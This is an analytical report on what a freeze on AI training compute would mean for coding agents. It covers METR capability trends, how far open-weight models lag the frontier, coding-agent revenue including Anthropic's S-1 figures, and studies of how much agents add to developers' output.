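A finished model does better with more compute, even without further training. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex completed half of the attack tasks that take human experts about 3.1 hours. Testers then re-ran its failures with a budget of ten million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and the length of task it could complete half the time rose to 10.5 hours. Part of the rise may be luck, since the model got a second try only where it had failed.

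A training ceiling would not stop this kind of gain, and the compute available for it is growing fast. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

Developers can also improve the scaffold, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. METR selects and adjusts a scaffold for each model before testing, because a poor scaffold causes failures that have little to do with the model's ability. A FLOP limit on training would not apply to scaffolds, and a company can rewrite one in an afternoon.

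Under a freeze, a programmer who had never used a coding agent could still start using one. Wider adoption of this kind spreads what the models can already do without making any model better.

### Coding ability without a ceiling

METR's time horizon, the most widely cited measure of AI coding ability, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, runs the model on each one six times, and fits a curve of success against human time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

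The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster after 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks, and the January forum post calculated from the new results that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, which is a doubling about every 3.6 months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted METR's data for closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) and found a slower doubling time of 5.5 months. It puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours.

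Models then became too capable for the test, and when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that called for judgment. METR's staff asked the models to design new tests for AI models and found none of the designs useful.

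The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

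Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic marking. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Programmers would probably lose less from a freeze than the METR trend alone suggests.

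Scores on ordinary coding benchmarks are also rising, though these benchmarks don't convert the gains into hours. Epoch AI combines software-engineering tests into one index, which Claude Fable 5.1 led in September 2026 with 167, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 164. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart on Epoch AI's general index.

### Open-weight models and a frozen frontier

Open-weight models trail the frontier by some months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a general index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap was longer for hacking, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the leading open model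 on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind.

Other measurements broadly agree, though they differ on which skill lags more. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the U.S. government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but similar on cyber to one from February 2026. Open models may look closer to closed models than they are, because developers can tune them to published tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

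Open-weight models stay behind the frontier because the frontier keeps moving. If it stopped, their developers would only need to repeat what others had already done, and they could learn from the stronger models' outputs. They would also need less compute. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given ability to a third each year, a laboratory with a third of the frontier's training compute could match the frontier after a year. If a freeze had begun in early December 2026 and open models had kept their pace, they would match the best public models overall around March 2027 and in hacking around the middle of that year.

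Those dates could slip. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the frontier could be further ahead than it appears. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed laboratories will gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users, which open developers mostly lack. A delay of a few months would not change much, because models at the ceiling would eventually run on home computers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less.

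### Three paths

With no ceiling, coding ability continues on its present trend. Under a leaky freeze, the law caps training compute at today's frontier, but developers keep improving their methods. A strict freeze also counts later training toward the cap and restricts research into better methods, and it applies in every country that could train such models. This is close to what the MIRI treaty proposes.

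The table shows the length of coding task a model could complete, as a multiple of today's. The path without a ceiling uses Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months, and the leaky freeze uses the 44% pace from the threefold example.

| Path | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 4.5 | 21 | 93 |
| Leaky freeze | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Strict freeze | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures are rough. With twofold or tenfold algorithmic progress, the leaky freeze would reach a multiple of 4.5 or 17 after three years instead of 7. Under the strict freeze, better scaffolds and more compute per task could still lengthen the tasks models can complete, perhaps threefold if the GPT-5.3-Codex result carried over to ordinary programming. The path without a ceiling is the least certain, because it extends a trend measured on tidy tasks well beyond anything METR has tested. The multiples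 also do not translate directly into money, since a task that takes ten times as long is not necessarily worth ten times as much.

If hacking skill keeps following coding skill, attackers' abilities would follow the same paths. Under the leaky freeze, their tools would still improve at a little under half the normal pace, and within about a year open-weight models without working filters would match the frozen frontier's hacking skill. A strict freeze set far enough below the frontier could prevent that for as long as governments enforced it, but open-weight models already published would remain in circulation.

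## What AI coding agents earn

Companies that sell coding agents earned little from them in 2024 and billions of dollars a year by early 2026, but the public figures vary in quality. Booked revenue is money a company has already earned, counted under accounting rules. AI companies prefer to announce run-rate revenue, which investors often call annual recurring revenue (ARR). Press reports usually give run rates too, often from unnamed insiders. Most public figures for individual coding products are run rates.

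### Product by product

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, was the best-known AI coding product in 2024. In July 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that Copilot was already a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. He put GitHub's annual revenue run rate at $2 billion but gave no figure for Copilot alone, so $2 billion is an upper limit on Copilot's.

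Cursor, made by the startup Anysphere, is a code editor with built-in AI. Anysphere announced a run rate of more than $500 million in June 2025 and $1 billion that November, and Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that the run rate had passed $2 billion. Devin, from the startup Cognition, was among the first agents sold as a software engineer that works alone. Cognition says that Devin's run rate rose from $1 million in September 2024 to $73 million in June 2025. Cognition then bought a competitor, Windsurf, so its later totals cover more than Devin.

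OpenAI includes its coding agent, Codex, in ChatGPT subscriptions and also charges for it by use. A subscriber who uses ChatGPT for both recipes and code pays one fee, and any split of that fee between the two would be arbitrary.

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. Its annualized revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the investor site Inter Capital. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, also gives $2.5 billion.

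| Product | Date | Revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | July 2024 | Under $2 billion | Upper limit, from the run rate of all of GitHub |
| Devin | September 2024 | $1 million | Run rate, from the company |
| Devin | June 2025 | $73 million | Run rate, from the company |
| Cursor | June 2025 | Over $500 million | Run rate, from the company |
| Cursor | November 2025 | $1 billion | Run rate, from the company |
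| Cursor | March 2026 | Over $2 billion | Press report of a run rate |
| Claude Code | November 2025 | $1 billion | Run rate, from an investor site |
| Claude Code | February 2026 | $2.5 billion | Run rate, from investor sources |
| OpenAI Codex | – | Mixed with ChatGPT | – |

None of these figures is booked revenue, and all of them are old for a market growing this fast. Anthropic's company-wide revenue run rate rose from about $30 billion in early April 2026 to about $81 billion at the end of October, and the coding products have probably grown a lot too.

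### Anthropic's accounts

Much better figures exist for Anthropic as a whole, because U.S. law required it to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in late 2026. It did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26. The first of two amendments in November added third-quarter results, and the second added the $81 billion run rate.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic’s revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It also recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion for the 2026 half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. The charge has little to do with whether Claude sells for more than it costs to run.

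The table shows booked revenue for each period and the run rate at or near its end. The revenue figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a ChatGPT-written analysis of the filing. Its 2025 total matches the breakdown that journalists took from the filing. The run rates up to April come from *The Fastest Revenue Ramp in Tech History* (2026), an anonymous page that quotes Anthropic's April statement. The later ones come from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

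| Period | Booked revenue | Run rate at or near the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | About $1 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $9 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $30 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | – |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $71 billion |
| October 2026 | – | About $81 billion |

Anthropic booked about $35 billion in revenue over the 12 months to September 2026, less than half of the $81 billion run rate it reported a month later. Both figures are accurate, but the run rate projects a year of revenue from about a month of charges. It multiplies the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and adds one month of subscription fees times 12. If usage still made up 80% of revenue in October, as it did in the first half of the year, the $81 billion is based on about $6.3 billion of actual charges.

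A run rate can overstate or understate a company's annual sales. One busy month pushes it up, and Anthropic cautions that holidays affect its run rate, that nobody outside the company has verified the figure, and that it may include sales to customers later found to have broken the rules. When sales are growing fast, a run rate understates the coming year. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025, and the company booked $33 billion in the next nine months.

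Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, from 144% the quarter before. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Customers kept that money, so growth in the value they got from Claude slowed less than growth in sales. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, partly because it was renting expensive computing capacity at short notice.

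(Anthropic has since listed on Nasdaq. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), which is easy to confuse with the run rate.)

### How much of it is coding

Anthropic's filing splits revenue by how customers pay, so it doesn't show how much comes from coding. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an analysis of the filing on a Chinese financial news site, gives $13.1 billion from usage charges and $3.2 billion from subscriptions for the first half of 2026. Programmers pay in both ways, but usage charges also come from insurers that run a customer-service bot on Claude, and subscriptions from students who want help with essays.

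Claude Code's revenue run rate is the best available starting point for estimating what AI coding agents earn. In February 2026 it made up about 18% of Anthropic's total run rate, which the company put at $14 billion. Coding's real share was almost certainly higher, because companies such as Anysphere buy Claude models directly to build their own coding tools, and that revenue isn't counted under Claude Code. Some people also use Claude Code for things other than programming, but that probably lowers coding's share by much less.

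PitchBook puts Anthropic's share of the enterprise market for coding tools at 54%. That figure doesn't show how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding, but PitchBook treats the company's dependence on coding as a risk, which suggests that its analysts think coding brings in a large share of revenue.

According to the filing, people on the Claude Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code cost their employers under $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. The summary above the Chinese article makes the much stronger claim that all Claude Code users spent 20 times as much.

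A made-up company shows how little we can conclude from the accurate version. It has 1,000 people on the plan, including 100 programmers who use Claude Code. The 900 office workers cost at most $67,500 a month, and the five heaviest programmers cost at most $7,500. If both groups cost that much, the other 95 programmers would have to average about $630 a month each for coding to make up half the bill. Perhaps they do, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

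Office use is also growing. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in January 2026, and reports that people adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Coding's share of revenue may therefore be falling even while coding revenue rises.

October's run rate of $81 billion a year includes a lot of income from work other than coding. Coding would account for about $16 billion of that if its share were a fifth, and about $40 billion if its share were half. The true figure is plausibly in or near that range, but the lower estimate relies on an eight-month-old ratio and the upper one is a guess.

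### Money counted twice

Adding up the revenues of AI companies overstates what customers spend, because the companies buy from one another. Suppose a programmer pays Cursor $100 a month. Cursor pays Anthropic $70 to use its Claude models, and Anthropic pays Amazon $35 for the computers that run them. The three companies report $205 of revenue, but the programmer spent only $100. The correct total counts either the final sale alone or what each company keeps after paying its supplier, which is $30, $35 and $35.

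Cursor pays Anthropic for model access, so adding Cursor's revenue to Anthropic's total counts some money twice. The product figures above don't overlap in this way, because Cursor's payments are not part of Claude Code's revenue, but their dates differ too much for their sum to mean much.

Figures in the filing put an upper limit on the overlap. In the first nine months of 2026, no single customer brought in more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue, so Anysphere paid it at most about $3.3 billion. The five largest customers together accounted for about 25%, or some $8 billion. Even if all five resold Claude inside their own coding tools, which is unlikely, the overlap would be at most about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, plus any sales through smaller resellers.

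Sales through cloud companies raise a similar difficulty, because some revenue may be counted twice. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic lists fees to such partners among its marketing costs, which suggests that it counts the full price customers pay as revenue. If a cloud company then reports its fee as revenue, that money appears in both companies' accounts.

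Amazon and Alphabet also own large stakes in Anthropic, and Ehsan points out that some of the money they invest returns to them when Anthropic pays for computing. This makes it hard to judge how much demand for their cloud services would exist without the investment. The investment does not inflate Anthropic's revenue, which comes from its customers.

In an essay, Epoch AI puts the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion a year and cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion. Many other firms in that market sell at a different stage of the supply chain, so whether the larger figure is right depends on how the estimate treats payments between those firms and the two companies.

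### Do buyers pay for the newest model?

Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, an Exponential View post, that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models at most six months old. Azhar takes this as a sign that new models drive growth. The figure does not by itself show that 80% of the revenue would soon be gone if no new models arrived.

The newest model's share of a seller's revenue measures how readily customers switch when something better is on sale, not what they would do if nothing better existed. In the example of the 100 small firms, every firm switches to the better agent as soon as it comes out, so the newest model brings in 100% of the seller's revenue. Under a freeze, the firms would keep paying for the old agent, and the seller would lose only a third of its sales. If the new agent had been barely better than the old one, the firms would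 still have switched, but a freeze would have cost the seller almost nothing.

Customers also have reasons to switch models that have little to do with ability. Rijo quotes Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, released two months earlier. Anthropic also retires old models, and warns investors that this can disrupt customers who have built on them. Customers whose model is being retired will move to a newer one whether or not it is better.

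Fast growth alone would bring newer models' share of revenue close to 80%. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third. If the first-quarter customers had kept spending the same amount on the same models, and all the additional spending had gone to models released since, the newer models would have brought in 72% of third-quarter revenue. To reach 80%, customers would have had to move only a bit over a quarter of the old spending to newer models.

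The evidence on why sales grew so fast is mixed. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that the business customers it had a year earlier were together spending roughly nine times as much. The measure leaves out individual subscribers. Better models could explain the increase, but so could companies extending Claude to more teams.

Epoch AI separates growth caused by better models from growth caused by diffusion, the spread of the technology to more users and uses. Diffusion slows after a few years. If every new level of ability starts a new wave of adoption, a freeze on ability prevents later waves but lets the current one continue. If adoption of advanced AI is instead one long wave, a freeze costs sellers less, because most of the growth would happen anyway.

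Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity suggests that sales of its existing models could still grow. The company says demand has exceeded what it can supply, and during a freeze, new data centers would let it serve customers it now turns away or limits. Cowork is another sign of this, since it gave office workers a new way to use the same family of models that programmers were already using.

The third quarter is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a seller's models disappoint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to a decline in the practical quality of Anthropic's models. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that summer is a slow season, and growth was still 47% in three months. But if the diagnosis is right, customers were reacting to Anthropic's position relative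 to OpenAI. Under a freeze that applied to everyone, no competitor could pull ahead in this way.

Sales therefore depend heavily on how widely the ceiling applies. If only American companies had to stop, buyers who want the newest model would move to a foreign one, and the 80% figure would be a fair guide to how quickly they might do so. Under a universal freeze, they would have no better model to move to, and most would probably keep paying for the best one available as long as its work was worth more than its price.

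They might well pay less for it, though. If open-weight models matched the frozen frontier within months, as the current gap suggests, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running a model. Anthropic's revenue could then fall sharply while its former customers did the same work on cheaper models.

### The computing bills

Anthropic has made spending commitments that assume its sales will keep rising. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing capacity. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Most of the rest is due from 2031 to 2045. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion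 in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, added up seven of Anthropic's infrastructure contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that 70% of that, about $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic would still owe it even if it used less.

If the amount due by the end of 2030 includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the remaining $381 billion is due over just over three years, or about $117 billion a year. If sales stayed at October's run rate of $81 billion a year, they would not cover that, even before salaries. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing. To keep that ratio, it would need about $240 billion of revenue a year, three times the October run rate.

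A freeze could therefore put Anthropic in serious financial trouble even if it kept all its customers. It would save some money on training because it would no longer need ever larger runs, and it could rent out spare capacity if others wanted it. The loss would fall first on its shareholders and the companies it has agreed to pay. The data centers would still exist, and somebody could run the existing models in them more cheaply than before. Society would lose the full value of the commitments only if the machines stood idle or the data centers that had been built had no other use.

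## What coding agents add to developers' output

The value of coding tools, as opposed to their revenue, depends on how much more work programmers finish with them. Measuring that means comparing their work with similar work done without AI. Researchers have run randomized trials, compared programmers' records before and after they adopted a tool, and asked programmers for their own estimates. The results range from a 19% slowdown to claims of tenfold gains. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted and which tools it tested.

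### Trials of the early tools

The largest randomized trials tested autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types and was the first kind of AI coding tool to sell widely. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. Each company gave GitHub Copilot to a random group of its programmers before the others. Across 4,867 programmers, Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Each company's results were too noisy to be informative alone. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments and the researchers analyzed the data. Less experienced programmers used Copilot more and gained more from it.

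These trials improved on earlier ones that used set exercises. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), for example, programmers raced to write a small web server in JavaScript, a task with a clear end and no existing code to understand. But the Copilot in the later trials could only complete code, not run programs or test repairs, so the 26% figure is now out of date.

METR's first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), covered the early agents. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, so each programmer worked under both conditions and differences in skill between people mattered less. When allowed AI, the programmers mostly used the code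 editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's models at the time.

Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown may not apply to many other developers. The participants knew their projects well, so an assistant could tell them little, and the projects were mature. Becker and colleagues examined 21 such features of the setting as possible explanations. The tools have also improved a lot since. The participants' misjudgment still matters, though. After using the tools for months, they were wrong about the effect by 39 percentage points, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much AI helps them.

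### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The 57 programmers in it, ten of them from the first trial, completed more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported the results. The ten returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

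METR believes both estimates are too low because it had trouble finding people and tasks for the trial's no-AI condition. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing number of programmers refused. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by refusing.

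A trial can miss a large saving if programmers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. Doing all ten takes 80 hours by hand and 44 with AI, a saving of 45%. If the programmer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure no saving. The actual bias was probably much smaller, since METR thinks only a minority of programmers and tasks were missing.

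Other problems were less serious. Some participants never finished tasks they had to do by hand. Those who ran an agent on one task while working on another found it hard to say how long either had taken. Some also said the quality of their work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that the programmers had predicted would go much faster with AI. The largest estimated gain for any one programmer was 25%, though chance probably inflates the largest of 57 estimates. If the tasks that programmers kept out of the experiment were even better suited to AI, the gain on them was probably larger than 12%, but the data aren't enough to estimate how much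 larger.

The refusals are also some evidence that developers value the tools. People turned down paid work on projects of their own choosing because they would have had to do half of it without AI. But a tool can make work more pleasant without making it faster.

### What programmers and AI companies report

Surveys give much larger estimates than trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

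The gap between speed and value arises because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a programmer spends a 30-hour week fixing three bugs, at ten hours each. With an agent, each fix takes five hours, and the programmer spends the other 15 hours building a dashboard that would have taken 45 hours by hand. The week's output would take 75 hours without AI, so the programmer seems 2.5 times as fast. But nobody would have spent 45 hours on that dashboard. If the dashboard is worth about as much as one bug fix, the value of the week's work has risen by a third, from three fixes to four.

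METR doubts even the value figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Its own staff, who know the results of the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

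AI companies' reports on their own engineering are mostly weak evidence because they rely on self-reported gains. According to O'Reilly, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported a productivity gain of 50%. A forum post by wunan quotes a comment on one of the company's system cards, in which heavy users of its models reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 times. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provides little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

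Anthropic has also reported a firmer figure. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors each merged (accepted into the main copy of a program) about eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Yet in April the company judged that AI was still well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. In November METR, an outside assessor, estimated that the pace had about doubled. An eightfold increase in code therefore went with a roughly twofold increase in the pace of progress, part of which did not come from AI.

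Estimates based on agents' records have the same problem as the dashboard. METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January and had an AI model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13, depending on the person. METR calls this a soft upper limit and believes the true gain was much lower. Epoch AI, which used AI judges in a similar way on engineers' output with Codex, makes the same objection that without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different.

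Lines of code and merged changes overstate what agents add to output for other reasons too. Agents tend to write longer code than people do for the same function. They also make it easy to add features and tests that no one would have written by hand, some of which are worth little. Companies that judge engineers by merged changes give them a reason to split their work into smaller changes.

### From written code to finished software

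Larger studies track what happens after code is written. Programmers save their changes in small bundles called commits. When a piece of work is ready, they submit a pull request to have colleagues check and merge the changes. They periodically publish a release, a numbered version for people to use. The website GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, keeps a public record of every step.

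*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2025) used a program trained to recognize AI-written code in 80 million commits by 200,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of new Python functions (small self-contained pieces of a program) in the United States by December 2024. A programmer who went from no AI to that level made only 2.4% more commits a quarter. Combining this effect with data on wages and the tasks in each occupation, the paper valued AI-assisted coding in the United States at $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion a year. Using the larger effects from randomized trials raised the value to between $64 billion and $96 billion. The nearly sevenfold difference comes from the productivity estimate alone. The data end before agents were in wide use, so both ranges describe an older technology.

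*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on agents. It combines public GitHub records of more than 100,000 programmers with Microsoft's private data on Copilot use. It matches each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compares how the two groups' output changed. It distinguishes autocomplete from two kinds of agent. Supervised agents work while the programmer watches and approves their steps, and unsupervised agents take a whole task and return a pull request.

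The table shows the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to each programmer's earlier output. The last column counts only work credited to the agent.

| Stage of the work | Autocomplete (2022) | Supervised agents (2025) | Unsupervised agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
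| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – |

Adding the columns gives the headline results of 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Unsupervised agents cannot publish releases, so their cell in that row is empty. Judging by the top row alone, programmers would seem to have become 17 times as productive.

Even the commit figures probably overstate the gain for professionals. Demirer and colleagues averaged each person's percentage change, so someone who went from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who went from 50 to 100. With supervised agents, commits rose 217% among the least active quarter of programmers and 62% among the most active quarter, who had been making about 21 commits a week. Professional programmers look more like the most active quarter.

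Programmers may also adopt a tool because they are about to get busy, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular tool for packaging software that involves no AI. Commits settled about 23% higher after people adopted it. Docker may itself increase output, so they treat 23% as the most this bias could add, far less than the 109% effect for supervised agents. The possible bias matters more for releases, where the effect is only 20%, although Docker's effect on later stages was smaller than on commits.

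Releases rose 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but barely changed among users of Codex or of Copilot's supervised agent. The researchers cannot tell whether Claude Code was the better tool or attracted better programmers.

Company records show a smaller effect. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzed 300 million records of engineering work at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. The records came from a firm that sells tools for tracking engineering teams. The study compared companies that had already adopted AI tools with companies that adopted them later or not at all. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The study measured finished work by counting the tasks and projects that companies closed after putting the new code into use. Both counts rose slightly, but the increases were too small to distinguish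 from zero, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Tasks did not get longer, so longer tasks were not hiding a gain.

The 12% limit applies to the whole company, including staff who never used the agents. If half the programmers at a typical adopting company used them, the limit for those users would be about 24%. The 20% rise in releases applies to individual users, so the two studies' results are closer than they look.

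Demirer and colleagues cite studies of agents by Sarkar and by Chen and others that find gains between these two, with 35% to 40% more code. But code that a team accepts quickly can slow it down later. *Agentic Much?* (2026) summarizes a study in which open-source projects that adopted Cursor produced code faster for the first two months, while warnings from automatic code checkers and the complexity of the code kept rising. Complex code takes longer to change, and a count of this month's commits leaves out that extra time.

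In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 programmers before and after they began working with agents, and compared them with 228 in projects without agent activity. The agent users wrote somewhat more tests and 77% longer pull request descriptions, while their own coding effort did not change much. Their reviews became quicker and more lenient, but this also happened in the projects without agents, so Awan attributes it to a wider change in how people develop software.

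### Why the gain shrinks along the way

Dubach estimates that writing code is 25% to 35% of the work of producing software. The rest includes deciding what to build, reviewing, testing, releasing and fixing what breaks. Faster coding alone could therefore increase a team's output by at most 33% to 54%, which is the gain if AI made writing code instant and programmers spent all the time they saved on the other stages.

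Demirer and colleagues model this idea as a series of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with human effort. The model's elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At a value above 1, plenty of code can make up for a shortage of reviewers. As the value approaches zero, code and reviewers become useful only in fixed proportions. An estimate of 0.25 best fits the GitHub data, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

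With that estimate, the model's formula for how much output rises at one stage when the stage before it produces A times as much is

gain = (θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ (theta) is the share of the stage's output that depends on the incoming code, and human effort at the stage stays the same. If θ is one half, doubling the code raises the output of the next stage by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount. The real figures would differ, because θ is unknown for each stage and programmers can move time from writing to reviewing, which the formula does not allow for.

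The strain is easiest to see in code review. Chen and Stratton found that after companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often sent the code back for changes. According to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French report on the study, review time rose 49% and requests for revisions nearly doubled. An agent can write a large change in minutes, but a colleague still has to understand it before adding it to a system that handles customers' money.

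Users are also a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, especially on Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a growing share of apps found almost no audience. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need longer to discover them. These counts exclude software that companies write for their own use, where agents might save a good deal of money.

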